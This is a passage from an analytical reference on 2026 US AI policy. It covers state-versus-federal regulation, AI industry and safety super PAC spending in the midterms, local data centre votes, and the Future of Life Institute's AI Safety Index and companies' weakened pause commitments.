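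Supporters of preemption then tried and failed to add it to a defence bill. President Trump instead signed an executive order on 11 December 2025, eight days before Hochul signed the RAISE Act. IAPP describes the order's two main tools as Justice Department lawsuits against state laws and cuts to states' federal broadband funding. The privacy group EPIC has contested every federal preemption move since then and argues that no president or agency can erase a state law, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026). EPIC is right about the executive order, since only Congress or a court can override state laws, although the loss of funding might persuade some states to give in.

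A court could find reasons to strike down SB 53. The Justice Department could argue that California is regulating business in other states, but the Supreme Court rejected a similar argument in 2023, when it upheld a California law on pork that mostly affected farmers elsewhere. A free speech challenge may be more serious. In 2024 a federal appeals court blocked part of a California law that made social media companies report how they dealt with subjects such as hate speech and extremism. A safety framework is more technical than those reports, but a company writing one also has to state its views on a contested subject. No court appears to have ruled on either SB 53 or the RAISE Act. Addicting Info's *Who gets to regulate AI?* treats Colorado's AI law as the test case. That law was written mainly to prevent discrimination in decisions such as hiring, so a ruling on it might settle little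 about frontier safety.

Congress had not passed a comprehensive AI law by early December 2026. The most developed compromise is the Great American AI Act, a draft that Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan released in June. Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard* explains that large developers would have to address and disclose catastrophic risks, while states could not make or enforce laws "targeting the development of AI models" for three years. That would suspend most of SB 53 and the RAISE Act. In return, the federal government would require twice-yearly audits of the leading developers, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). Labour unions and consumer groups objected, and House Democrats rejected the draft within hours. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year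 preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that a safety group said the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

The draft offers campaigners the audits that California dropped. The state laws probably helped to win that offer, because companies that want to escape them have a reason to accept federal duties in exchange. But AI could change a lot in three years, and the states could not step in if federal officials enforced the audits weakly. Klaassen, Klonick and Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, think the new Democratic majorities in Congress could bring a federal standard and tougher oversight, but they do not expect a federal standard to end the patchwork of state laws. Any bill would need President Trump's signature or enough votes to override his veto.

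## Campaign money in the 2026 US midterm elections

In August 2025, a month after the Senate refused to stop states from regulating AI, a group of technology investors and executives launched Leading the Future, a network of super PACs, to help elect a Congress more favourable to them. Super PACs are political committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but cannot coordinate with candidates. Other donors then began spending to protect politicians who favour regulation, or to punish those who take the industry's money. In November 2026 Democrats won both houses of Congress, and safety advocates described the result as a defeat for the AI industry.

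### Three groups of spenders

Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who founded the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, gave Leading the Future $25 million each. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna gave another $25 million (Gage, 2026, *The AI factions*). The network wants light regulation and one federal AI law that overrides state laws. The industry argues that 50 different sets of rules would slow development and give China an advantage (Stan, 2026, *What AI companies want for their midterm millions*).

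Public First started a few months later to counter Leading the Future, and wants binding rules for frontier developers. Anthropic gave $40 million to Public First's nonprofit arm, Public First Action, but barred it from spending the company's money on elections (Sledge, 2026, *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*). Dario Amodei gave $1 million of his own, and Anthropic researchers also gave to the network's super PACs. Both networks have one arm for each party because they expect to need votes from Democrats and Republicans.

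Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together set out to defeat candidates close to the AI industry. Guardrails draws support from AI company employees and unions of teachers and professors, and had raised $11.7 million by October. Tomorrow Together is a Democratic group co-led by Rob Flaherty, who worked on Kamala Harris's 2024 presidential campaign. Gage calls these groups "AI populists" because they object mainly to who controls AI. They want to make the industry's money so unpopular that accepting it loses a candidate more votes than the advertisements it buys can win.

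Some individuals donated because they had watched the cryptocurrency industry do the same two years earlier. Jacob Eliosoff, who runs a cryptocurrency fund and takes part in New York's effective altruism community, told Curi (2026, *AI safety money floods into political races*) that he gave because politicians seemed afraid to speak. He supported members of both parties who appeared open to taking AI risks seriously.

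### Why the advertisements were about other things

Leading the Future and Public First spent more than $50 million in nearly 50 races, but their television and digital advertisements largely avoided AI (Curi, 2026, *Three questions that will define AI's political power*). A super PAC that wants a candidate to win will use whichever subject moves the most votes in that district, and AI was seldom that subject.

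Legislators were a second audience for the advertisements. Voters might see 30 seconds about immigration or health care, but legislators who follow politics know who paid for it and why. Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC, used this method in 2024, when it spent tens of millions of dollars to punish a few critics and reward friends in both parties so that others would hesitate to oppose it.

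A network can frighten many legislators by attacking only a few. Suppose, with invented figures, that it can afford to attack 5 of the 435 members of the House, and that each attack raises the target's chance of losing by 20 percentage points. Random targeting would raise the average member's risk by only about 0.2 points. But if only 25 members sponsor strong AI bills and the network chooses its targets from that group, each sponsor's average risk rises by 4 points, which gives members a good reason to leave sponsorship to a colleague.

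Public First had the same reason to avoid AI in its advertisements. However, a candidate who wins on other subjects has no evidence that voters wanted an AI law. Guardrails and Tomorrow Together ran advertisements about AI because their plan required voters to connect a candidate with the industry. A few of the industry's allies also mentioned AI. In Kansas, a conservative group called Alliance for a Better Future supported the Republican senator Roger Marshall, who lost. The group promoted AI and warned that Bernie Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez would regulate it for their own benefit.

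### Alex Bores's primary

The first big test came in June 2026, in the Democratic primary for New York's 12th congressional district. Leading the Future wanted to make an example of candidates like Alex Bores, a state assemblyman who co-wrote New York's RAISE Act. It spent more than $8.1 million against him, while Public First spent about $15 million supporting him, according to Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*. Bores finished second to Micah Lasher.

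Leading the Future could now show other legislators that the author of a strict AI bill had lost. But Lasher had also campaigned on AI safety, so the industry had spent $8 million on a race that another supporter of regulation won. The losing side spent nearly twice as much as the winning side, which counts against the view that money decides these races. Negative advertising may do more per dollar, or Lasher may have been the stronger candidate, but one primary isn't enough to tell which.

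Sledge puts the two networks' combined spending on Bores a little lower, at $21.3 million, or 42% of the $50.7 million they spent on all the primaries. Bores told The Intercept that the money "really served to elevate the issue of AI". As the losing candidate, he has a reason to believe that, but the primary did bring AI policy far more coverage than it usually gets in a House race. It also showed candidates who might be targeted in future that someone might pay to defend them.

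### The retreat in the autumn

By October the industry's network had become much more cautious. Sledge found that only 5% of AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general election races. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), a summary of the same Intercept analysis, adds that Leading the Future had spent $7.4 million on the general election by 26 October and still had $34 million in cash. Brockman withdrew a planned second gift of $25 million, partly because OpenAI's staff revolted. Sam Altman said that month that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

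Campaign finance experts told Sledge they thought the industry had discovered how much people disliked data centres and feared for their jobs. That explanation fits the timing, but Leading the Future had other reasons to hold back. Giving money to a candidate in a safe seat still wins goodwill from someone who will be in Congress next year, and the network says it is planning for several elections. It told Curi that an AI law will need 60 votes in the Senate, so serious supporters of safety should build a broad coalition. By then it had backed more than 15 Democrats and more than 25 Republicans.

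The populist groups did the opposite. Guardrails launched advertisements in October against candidates of both parties in Arizona, Montana, North Carolina and California. Tomorrow Together was still launching new ones in the last week, against Republicans in Michigan, Wisconsin, Arizona and Pennsylvania.

### How much money there was

Published totals range from $72.3 million to $110 million. The lowest comes from Transformer's campaign finance tracker, which by 6 November had recorded $27.9 million from the industry's side and $44.4 million from the safety and populist groups. It counts independent expenditures (money outside groups spend urging people to vote for or against a candidate) reported to the Federal Election Commission. A second tracker, run by the technology writer Molly White, counted $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats. Bloomberg's total was $110 million.

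Public First's own figure explains much of the gap. The group claims to have spent $63 million, $18.6 million more than Transformer's tracker shows for all the safety and populist groups together. The rest probably went on things that do not count as independent expenditures, such as polling, staff and issue advertisements. Replacing the tracker's $44.4 million with $63 million brings the total to about $91 million, before adding anything for Guardrails or Tomorrow Together. Bloomberg's figure is plausible if it includes this wider spending.

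Published totals can differ even for a single race. The official record shows $3.2 million from Leading the Future's network for Darline Graham, a Republican in South Carolina, while White counted nearly $4.1 million of AI money and Stan reports $4.8 million. Leading the Future's accounts are particularly hard to follow because, according to The Intercept, it sent more than $30 million through newly created Delaware corporations. A watchdog group alleges that this broke disclosure rules.

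These totals exclude most of the money from Elon Musk, who owns an AI company and gave more than $400 million to midterm campaigns. His reasons went well beyond AI, but the totals depend heavily on whether donations like his count as "AI money".

Transformer's tracker is the best of these counts for judging influence on particular races, because it covers only spending on named candidates. By that count, groups favouring regulation spent about 60% more than the industry's side, although safety advocates often describe themselves as outspent.

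### What happened in the races

Some of the most informative results come from races where the two sides' money met, or where a group backed the less usual party:

| Race | AI money | Result |
|---|---|---|
| South Carolina, Senate | Leading the Future for Darline Graham (R), $3.2 to $4.8 million | Graham lost to Annie Andrews (D) |
| Montana 1 | Leading the Future for Aaron Flint (R), about $590,000; Guardrails against him | Flint lost |
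| North Carolina 1 | Leading the Future for Laurie Buckhout (R) in her primary, $509,000; Guardrails against her, $612,000 | Buckhout lost |
| Colorado 8 | Public First against Gabe Evans (R), $600,000 | Evans lost to Manny Rutinel (D) |
| Alabama 2 | Public First for Rhett Marques (R) in his primary, $960,000 | Marques lost |
| Florida 25 | Leading the Future for Jared Moskowitz (D); Public First for Scott Singer (R) | Moskowitz won |
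| Nebraska, Senate | Public First for Pete Ricketts (R) in his primary, $263,000 | Ricketts won |
| California 34 | Guardrails against Jimmy Gomez (D) | Gomez lost |

Most of the sums come from White's *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways* (2026). Rutinel had sponsored Colorado's AI law. You Can Push Back, a super PAC funded mainly by the cryptocurrency billionaire Chris Larsen, also spent $977,000 to help him in his primary. Scott Wiener, who wrote California's two AI safety bills, won a heavily Democratic San Francisco seat with Public First's support.

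Public First called the results "a crushing blow to the AI industry’s anti-regulatory efforts". The Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 pause letter, published a statement by its head of US policy titled *The pro-human movement is winning* (Kleinman, 2026). Both had some grounds for these claims, since Leading the Future lost the three competitive races Gage lists, in South Carolina, Montana and North Carolina, and Alliance for a Better Future's Senate candidates in Maine, Michigan and Iowa also lost.

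But Democrats gained more than 40 House seats, and a candidate's party predicts the results much better than AI money does. Public First says 10 of its 17 candidates won. Gage names nine of the 17, and all four Democrats among them won, while four of the five Republicans lost. If support for AI safety had been attracting many votes, it should have helped the Republicans as well. The Florida race is especially hard to count as a safety victory, because a Democrat backed by the industry's network beat the candidate backed by Public First.

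The populist groups have a more impressive record, with 11 defeats for 11 targets. Those targets were only ten politicians, because both groups opposed Ohio senator Jon Husted, and nine of the ten were Republicans. If each Republican in a close race had an 85% chance of losing in a year like this, and the races were independent, all nine would lose about 23% of the time (0.85⁹ ≈ 0.23). The real chance would be higher, because a national swing moves close races together. Both groups also chose their targets late, after polls had shown which Republicans were in trouble.

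The defeat of Gomez, the only Democrat among them, is the best evidence that Guardrails made a difference, because a wave of support for Democrats cannot easily explain why a sitting Democrat lost. However, he had nearly lost in 2022, before any AI super PAC existed. To measure the groups' effect properly, a researcher would have to check whether the Republicans they attacked lost more ground than similar Republicans they left alone.

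Groups on every side can also improve their record by choosing easy races. White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, gives the example of Fairshake, which reported winning 86 of 93 races. It won all 74 in which its candidate was a clear or likely favourite, but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones. About half of its $154.5 million went to candidates who lost. White argues that such groups have influence because legislators fear them, and that a visible failure reduces that fear. If so, Leading the Future's defeats could weaken its influence even if AI had nothing to do with them.

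### What voters had in mind

In an NBC exit poll, 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote. That looks hard to reconcile with surveys taken a few weeks earlier. *Was this the AI election?* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) cites a New York Times and Siena poll that let people name any issue as the most important, and fewer than 0.5% named AI or data centres. In a Reuters and Ipsos poll, 3% picked AI as the country's most important problem.

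Most of the difference comes from the questions asked. Voters could call any number of issues major factors, and many chose more than one. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *US Midterms Favor Candidates Backing AI Regulation*, point out that more people cited government corruption, the cost of living and the Iran war than AI. The exit poll also combined AI with data centres, so the 56% would include voters worried only about data centres raising their electricity bills. Calling an issue a major factor also doesn't show which way it moved someone's vote.

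The economy explains the Democratic victory better. *Exit polls of 2026 voters find Democrats had edge* (Knox, 2026) reports that voters were most concerned about economic issues and strongly preferred Democrats on them. CBS News (2026) also found that the economic issues that helped Donald Trump win in 2024 hurt his party in 2026.

Brad Carson, who leads Public First, argues that a small group of committed voters can still decide a close race. Hashim and colleagues compare AI with abortion and gun safety, which most voters never ranked among their top five issues. If 3% of a district's voters chose on AI alone, and split two to one for the candidate who favours regulation instead of evenly, that candidate would gain one percentage point on the opponent. That is enough to win a very close race but not to produce a gain of 40 seats.

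Campaigns seem to have believed that the subject moved votes. Tech Oversight's *The AI Election* (2026) found 136 federal and governors' races in which Democrats or their allies ran advertisements about holding technology companies to account, at a cost of perhaps $60 million, compared with two such advertisements from 2020 to 2024. Tech Oversight campaigns against large technology companies and wants Democrats to keep running these advertisements, so it had reason to count generously. But candidates usually test their messages before paying to broadcast them, and 136 races are too many to dismiss. This is a large change from the spring, when Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2026) reported that only 6% of senior congressional staff expected AI or data centres to be among voters' top three issues.

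### Forty defeats for data centres

Voters gave a much clearer answer on data centres, going against the industry in 40 of 41 local measures across ten states. Almost 20 of the measures were in Ohio, and the industry's only win was in Harwood, North Dakota. According to reporting quoted in *A generative election* (Merchant, 2026), Edgewater, Florida, wrote a ban into its city charter, and Perry, Ohio, set financial and operating conditions for large data centre companies that seek tax breaks.

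Opinion had turned quickly. Brookings' *Why data centers are a top issue in the 2026 midterms* (2026) cites a September 2025 poll in which the public was evenly split, with 44% in support. Levy's *Data center controversies have transformed midterms* (2026) reports that by August 2026 local opposition had grown so much that Trump was publicly defending the industry. The 41 places are not typical, since a measure usually reaches the ballot where residents have already organised, but CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) also found big majorities of voters against data centres in their own communities.

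It is unclear whether any of this anger will help campaigners concerned with existential risk to pass a law on frontier models, since much of it was about other issues. Tech Oversight found that Democratic advertisements most often linked data centres and technology companies to the cost of living or to corruption. The party's House campaign committee, which posts suggested lines of attack online for outside groups to use, concentrated on Republicans who had backed $80 billion in tax breaks for data centre developers. A new member of Congress could keep every promise in such an advertisement by ending the tax breaks and making developers pay for their own power, without regulating frontier models.

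A few candidates did campaign on the larger danger. Abdul El-Sayed, who won Michigan's Senate seat, wants a ban on superintelligence and a cabinet-level agency for AI, and called AI the most important issue before the vote. He tied it to jobs and living costs, an approach consistent with the findings of the message experiments. In Montana, one advertisement showed the safety researcher Paul Christiano warning that AI might cause human extinction. These examples show that a candidate can raise the subject and still win, at least in a good year for their party.

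Limits on data centres might also slow AI development directly, because companies need data centres to train and run models. *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (Hashim, 2026) quotes a Goldman Sachs warning that short-term moratoria could affect about 45% of planned growth in US capacity. But companies could move some of that construction elsewhere.

Hashim thinks the election made strong AI legislation much more likely, even though AI did not decide the result. Democrats have said repeatedly that AI is a priority, their majorities are large, and members of Congress have less reason to fear the industry's super PACs. He expects a bill with mandatory testing and government approval of the most powerful models to pass in early 2027. The bill's passage depends more on which politicians won than on why, so it could pass even if data centre opponents do not care about extinction.

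Passing a bill would require some Republican votes. The morning after the election, Hashim thought Democrats might end up with 56 senators and as many as 261 House members. They would then need 4 Republican senators to reach the 60 votes that most Senate bills need, and 11 Republican senators and 29 Republican House members to override a Trump veto.

### Whether AI becomes a party issue

This arithmetic makes partisanship a serious problem for safety campaigners, and the election probably made it worse. More than 130 campaigns taught voters to connect AI companies with Republicans. Shaunna Thomas, who runs Guardrails, told Curi that the Republican leadership is on the wrong side of public opinion about AI and that this is "a very important place for Democrats to be stepping into". Trump's allies have been attacking Anthropic and the effective altruists. Public First tried to elect Republicans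 who favour safety rules, but most of those it backed will not be in Congress.

Some Republicans have also campaigned against the AI industry. A Trump-backed super PAC attacked Democrats for their links to data centres, and Florida's Republican attorney general advertised his lawsuit against OpenAI. Voters in conservative towns rejected data centres too. The parties' leaders may be moving apart faster than their voters, who still mostly agree on remedies.

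An experiment from before the election offers some reassurance, though less than the paper's title suggests. In *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026) surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in late 2024. They randomly assigned participants to read one of three versions of a three-paragraph political statement about the economic effects of AI and automation, or to a control group that read none. The optimistic version promised more jobs and policies to promote the technology, the pessimistic one predicted fewer jobs and promised to protect workers, and the balanced one combined the two. All participants then answered policy questions and could sign one of three Change.org petitions.

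In the control group, 64% wanted politicians to intervene. The pessimistic statement raised that share by 6.7 percentage points and the balanced one by 4, while the optimistic one lowered it by 2.6. The statements also brought people's views closer together. Those who began with a favourable view of the technology responded more to the pessimistic statement, and those with an unfavourable view to the optimistic one.

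Battiston and colleagues conclude that politicising AI makes people less willing to act. But willingness to sign a petition fell, by about 3 points, after the optimistic and balanced statements, and few safety campaigners would use either. The finding is less of a concern for campaigners with a pessimistic message. A greater concern is that almost 43% of all participants said they would sign a petition, but only about 3% did so on the website.

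The experiment also left out party affiliation, the factor most likely to divide voters. The statements came from a fictitious source so that readers would not take them for a real leader's speech, but people often decide what they think of a policy after learning which party supports it. A new version could attribute the same pessimistic statement to a Democrat for some readers and a Republican for others. If Republican readers rejected it only when it came from a Democrat, Guardrails' strategy could win seats while making it harder to find the Republican votes a law would need. Some Democrats already object to the group for a different reason, fearing that its attacks on Democrats could help elect Republicans who are less inclined to regulate AI.

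### Anthropic's interest in the result

The most obvious objection to Public First is that much of its money comes from Anthropic, which would be subject to the rules Public First promotes and might benefit from them. Critics make the same charge of regulatory capture against Amodei's plan to pace AI development, but campaign money strengthens it, because members of Congress who owe their seats partly to Anthropic's staff and allies may listen more carefully when the company asks for a change in a bill.

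Anthropic's ban on using its gift for elections keeps the company's own money out of campaigns, but the gift can still help them indirectly. Suppose Public First Action had planned to spend $10 million from other donors on policy education. If Anthropic pays for that education instead, the nonprofit can spend the other donors' $10 million on something else, including elections where the law and those donors allow it.

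Public First's supporters can reply that the alternative in 2026 was to let Leading the Future spend unopposed. Leading the Future's donors had at least as much at stake, since Andreessen Horowitz invests in AI companies and Brockman helps run one. A politician who expects to face millions of dollars of attacks without help for proposing an audit will probably not propose it. Donors such as Eliosoff, who has no AI company to protect, gave for that reason. Strict rules would also bind Anthropic, which would be among the first companies affected by any limit on how fast developers may release new models.

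The reply justifies a counterweight, but not one that depends so heavily on a single developer. Anthropic's $40 million is more than three times what Guardrails had raised by October. A legislator could learn a lot about Public First's independence by watching what it does when a safety bill includes something Anthropic opposes, such as a ban on superintelligence that would stop the company's research.

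## Grading companies: the AI Safety Index

Grading companies publicly puts pressure on them without going through voters or politicians. The Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 pause letter, has published four editions of its AI Safety Index since December 2024. The index grades leading AI developers on safety from A+ to F. Max Tegmark, the physicist who leads the institute, wants the grades to start a "race to the top". If customers, recruits and investors prefer a developer with a better grade, its rivals have a commercial reason to copy the practices that earned it.

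### How conduct becomes a grade

The fourth edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) came out in July and covers nine companies. The institute's staff gathered evidence on 37 indicators until 3 June. Most of it was public, including safety policies, the documents companies release with new models, results on outside safety tests, and news reports. Staff also sent each company 35 questions about things companies rarely disclose, such as how employees can report dangers. Five of the nine answered.

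The indicators fall into six domains: risk assessment (6 indicators), current harms (9), safety frameworks (4), existential safety (4), governance and accountability (4), and information sharing (10). Staff sent the evidence to seven outside experts, who gave each company a letter grade in the domains they knew best. The reviewers judged companies against fixed standards rather than against one another, and could give each indicator as much weight as they liked. The institute then turned the letters into numbers (A is 4, B is 3, and a plus or minus moves the grade by about 0.3) and averaged them:

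$$\text{overall score} = \frac{g_1 + g_2 + g_3 + g_4 + g_5 + g_6}{6}$$

Each *g* is the average of the reviewers' grades in one domain. Anthropic's six domain grades were C+, B-, B-, D+, B and B+, or 2.3, 2.7, 2.7, 1.3, 3.0 and 3.3, which average 2.55. Its published score is slightly higher, at 2.66, because the institute rounds each domain's average down to get these letters.

The index weights its domains equally, which affects the overall grades a good deal. Existential safety, which covers whether a company has a credible plan for controlling AI smarter than people, counts for no more than information sharing. If it counted for half of the total, the same letter grades would give Anthropic 2.05, a C.

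The indicator on the quality of whistleblowing policies shows how the index turns evidence into a grade. Staff drew up 29 criteria, mostly from international standards, and scored each company from 0 to 10 on each, giving 0 where they found no information. Anthropic got 10 for letting employees report anonymously and keep talking to the investigator, and 0 for lacking a right of appeal. Its scores averaged 8.3 for reporting channels, 7 for protection from retaliation, 3 for investigations, 0 for checks on whether the system works, and 10 for provisions specific to AI. Those five figures average 5.7, compared with scores of 5.6 for Google, 5.4 for OpenAI and 4.7 for Meta.

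Reviewers saw these scores alongside evidence on each company's legal structure, how much of its policy was public, and how it had treated employees who spoke out, then gave each company one letter grade for the whole governance domain. Anthropic got a B and Google DeepMind a C-, although their whistleblowing scores were almost identical. Google had not published its policy, and an engineer had accused it of unfairly dismissing him after he protested against its military work. Google denies the accusation. Meta got a D+, partly because it was enforcing an agreement that bars a former director from disparaging the company, with a $50,000 penalty for each breach. Conduct therefore affects the grades, but outsiders can't tell by how much because the institute keeps each reviewer's grades confidential.

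### The grades since 2024

| Company | December 2024 | July 2025 | December 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C (2.13) | C+ (2.64) | C+ (2.67) | C+ (2.66) |
| OpenAI | D+ (1.32) | C (2.10) | C+ (2.31) | C (2.28) |
| Google DeepMind | D+ (1.55) | C- (1.76) | C (2.08) | C (2.01) |
| Meta | F (0.65) | D (1.06) | D (1.10) | D+ (1.32) |
| Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI) | D (1.11) | F (0.62) | D (1.12) | D- (0.88) |
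| Alibaba Cloud | – | – | D- (0.98) | D- (0.87) |
| xAI | D- (0.75) | D (1.23) | D (1.17) | F (0.65) |
| DeepSeek | – | F (0.37) | D (1.02) | F (0.47) |
| Mistral | – | – | – | F (0.33) |
| *Indicators* | 42 | 33 | 35 | 37 |
| *Reviewers* | 7 | 6 | 8 | 7 |

The six companies graded in every edition averaged 1.25 in 2024, 1.57 and 1.74 in the two editions of 2025, and 1.63 in July 2026. These averages are not strictly comparable, because the Future of Life Institute changed its method between editions. The largest gain came between the first two editions, when staff replaced many of the indicators in the *FLI AI Safety Index 2024* (2024). In July 2026 staff added indicators on military work and on how companies respond to serious incidents. The grading panels have also changed, and only four people have served on all four.

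Some swings in the scores are hard to explain by the companies' conduct alone. DeepSeek's score nearly tripled in five months and then more than halved. Z.ai also gained half a point in December 2025, while none of the other five companies graded in both 2025 editions gained more than 0.32. The institute's letter grades can also make small changes look important, as when OpenAI fell from C+ to C by losing 0.03 points.

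### What companies did in response

Meta rose from sixth place to fourth. Its score increased by 0.22, but xAI and Z.ai, which had been ahead of it, fell so far that Meta would have come fourth without improving.

Meta did some of what the institute had asked. The December edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) urged the company to answer the survey, and Meta answered the next one. It also published a more detailed safety framework and tested its models more. Its grade for current harms fell from D+ to D-. The improvements have good explanations other than the index. Reviewers noticed a change in Meta's attitude after a leadership reshuffle, and SB 53's requirement to publish a framework took effect in January 2026.

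Whistleblowing policies are a better test of the index's influence, because the institute made the same request to four companies. In July 2025 the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) advised Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI to publish their full policies, as OpenAI had already done. A year later, only Anthropic of the four had published one. According to AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025), it covers only suspected breaches of Anthropic's safety framework, and other misconduct falls under policies that were still private.

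The index was one of several pressures on Anthropic. AIWI, a nonprofit that supports whistleblowers in AI, had started a campaign in July 2025 for companies to publish their whistleblowing policies, with more than 35 signatories. One company responded with a cease-and-desist letter, according to Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?*. California's SB 53 was also about to require an anonymous way for employees to report catastrophic risks. AIWI credits Anthropic with publishing without pressure from regulators or a scandal, but Anthropic's *Sharing our compliance framework for California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act* (2025) appeared the day after AIWI's article, so the company was clearly thinking about the law. AIWI also helped the institute assess the policies, so its campaign was not fully separate from the index.

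Tegmark makes larger claims for the index. In December 2025 he told Kulp that companies had begun to take it more seriously, citing Google's openness about its whistleblowing policy (*It's 'kind of jarring'*, 2025). Google had described the policy in its survey answers but had not published it. In July 2026 he said the survey was "already having an impact in internal discussions" and noted that more than half of the companies had answered it (Axios, *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*).

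Two of six companies gave substantial answers to the institute's survey in 2024, five of eight in December 2025 and five of nine in July 2026. The institute had made answering easier by cutting the survey from 85 questions to 35, and it counts an answer in a company's favour. A company that fills in the survey probably cares about its grade, but that doesn't make its models safer.

More expensive practices have not followed the same pattern. In July 2025 Anthropic was the only company running trials with human participants to test whether its AI could help someone cause biological harm. A year later reviewers found that no company had run such a trial on the flagship model they were grading.

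### The Seoul promises and how companies weakened them

The most serious retreat was from promises about what companies would do if a model became too dangerous. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, leading developers signed the voluntary Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Each promised to publish a safety framework by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, setting out what level of risk it would consider intolerable and how it would keep its models below that level. Each also promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if it could not keep the risk below that level. The companies chose their own thresholds.

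The institute tracks whether each company signed and whether it has published a framework. In December 2024 all six companies in the index had signed, but only Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published a framework. By July 2026 Meta and xAI had published theirs too. Z.ai and Mistral had signed but were more than a year late with theirs, and DeepSeek and Alibaba had never signed. The institute relies largely on companies' own reports to judge whether they follow their frameworks. Anthropic and Meta reported that they had substantially implemented theirs.

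A company can pass these checks and still remove the promise that gave its framework force. The reviewers concluded that four companies had weakened or dropped promises to pause. The changes are visible in successive versions of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework and Meta's policy, which it has renamed the Advanced AI Scaling Framework:

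| Company | Earlier promise | Later position |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Pause training if its safety measures fall behind its models' abilities (2023) | Consider a pause, depending on competitors (February 2026) |
| OpenAI | Stop developing a model if its risk remains "critical" despite safeguards (2023) | May relax its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards (April 2025) |
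| Google DeepMind | Put development or deployment on hold, or add other protections, if safeguards are not ready (May 2024) | May adopt the framework's protections only if other developers adopt similar ones (February 2025) |
| Meta | Stop developing a model that reaches its "critical" threshold (February 2025) | Weaker pause commitment, according to the reviewers (2026) |

A reasonable argument for these conditions is that a careful developer that stops alone may only hand the lead to a less careful one. In its version, OpenAI says that before relaxing a requirement it will confirm that the risks have changed, announce the decision, and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's.

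But someone has to decide when the condition in a conditional promise has been met. The institute noted that when Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the option of a coordinated pause in mid-2026, neither defined what would trigger it, what would end it, or who would decide. If every company may lower its standards because another has, the least careful developer sets the standard for all of them.

I think the grades reflected this retreat badly. Anthropic weakened its pause promise in February 2026, and its grade for safety frameworks then rose from C+ to B-. Meta's rose from D+ to C-. Reviewers rewarded the new documents for their detail, including Anthropic's provisions for outside review, even though one reviewer wrote that Anthropic's retreat had undermined safety frameworks "across the board". The first edition had an indicator for conditional pauses, but by July 2025 the institute had replaced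 it and the others in that domain with four broader ones. A separate indicator would have made the weaker promise harder to overlook in a better-drafted document.

These results fit the account of a company's decision at the start of this reference. A good grade adds a little to *B*, what a company gains from people who prefer a careful developer. That may be enough to persuade it to answer a survey or publish a whistleblowing policy. But a company that pauses can lose its lead over its rivals, and no letter grade is likely to make up for that.

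### Ratings in other industries

Aaron Chatterji and Michael Toffel (2010), in *How Firms Respond to Being Rated*, studied several hundred American companies that a well-known agency had rated on their environmental record. Companies with poor ratings later cut toxic emissions more than companies with better ratings or none. The effect was strongest where improvement was cheap and in heavily regulated industries. This is encouraging for the index, since AI developers can still make many cheap improvements, but it also suggests that ratings work best alongside regulation.

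Restaurant hygiene grades are the most famous success, but the evidence for them has weakened. Los Angeles County began requiring restaurants to display grades in their windows in 1998. *The Effect of Information on Product Quality* (Jin and Leslie, 2003) found that inspection scores rose, customers responded to the grades, and hospital admissions for food-borne illness fell by about 20%. *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader, 2019) re-examined the illness figures with better data. It found that a major salmonella outbreak had hit southern California before grading began, and that illness afterwards fell just as much in nearby counties that had not changed their grading.

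Even if restaurant hygiene grades do work, the AI Safety Index lacks two of their advantages. Hygiene inspectors examine the kitchen themselves, while the institute relies mostly on what AI companies have written about their own practices. Restaurants also display their grades in the window, where customers can see them when deciding whether to go in, but people don't see an AI company's grade when they open its chatbot.

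Ratings can also do harm when the people being rated find easier ways to score well than improving. *Is More Information Better?* (Dranove et al., 2003) found that public report cards on heart surgery in New York and Pennsylvania led surgeons and hospitals to favour healthier patients, and left sicker patients worse off. An AI company could similarly raise its grade by running only the tests it expects to pass, or by choosing lenient evaluators.

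### Objections to the grades

Axios points out that the Future of Life Institute has long campaigned for aggressive action on AI risk and that several reviewers share its concerns. Sneha Revanur, for example, leads Encode, which co-sponsored SB 1047. The institute lists the index among its projects on its home page, beside a campaign called "Protect What's Human".

Two of the ten information-sharing indicators record whether a company answered the institute's own survey and whether it endorsed the 2025 Statement on Superintelligence, which the institute organised. I don't think endorsement belongs in a safety grade, because a company could be very careful and still disagree with a ban. If reviewers weighted all ten indicators equally, these two would make up a thirtieth of the overall score, or at most 0.14 points. That is small, but a much smaller difference in score lowered OpenAI's grade.

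The institute has fairly good evidence against the charge of bias, because companies whose leaders have backed its campaigns also get poor grades. Elon Musk signed its pause letter and gave it $10 million in 2015, but his company xAI failed. The chief executive of Z.ai signed the superintelligence statement, and Z.ai got a D-. The institute also publishes the evidence it gave the reviewers, so companies can point out errors in it. It could also publish each reviewer's grades without names, so that outsiders could see how much the reviewers disagreed.

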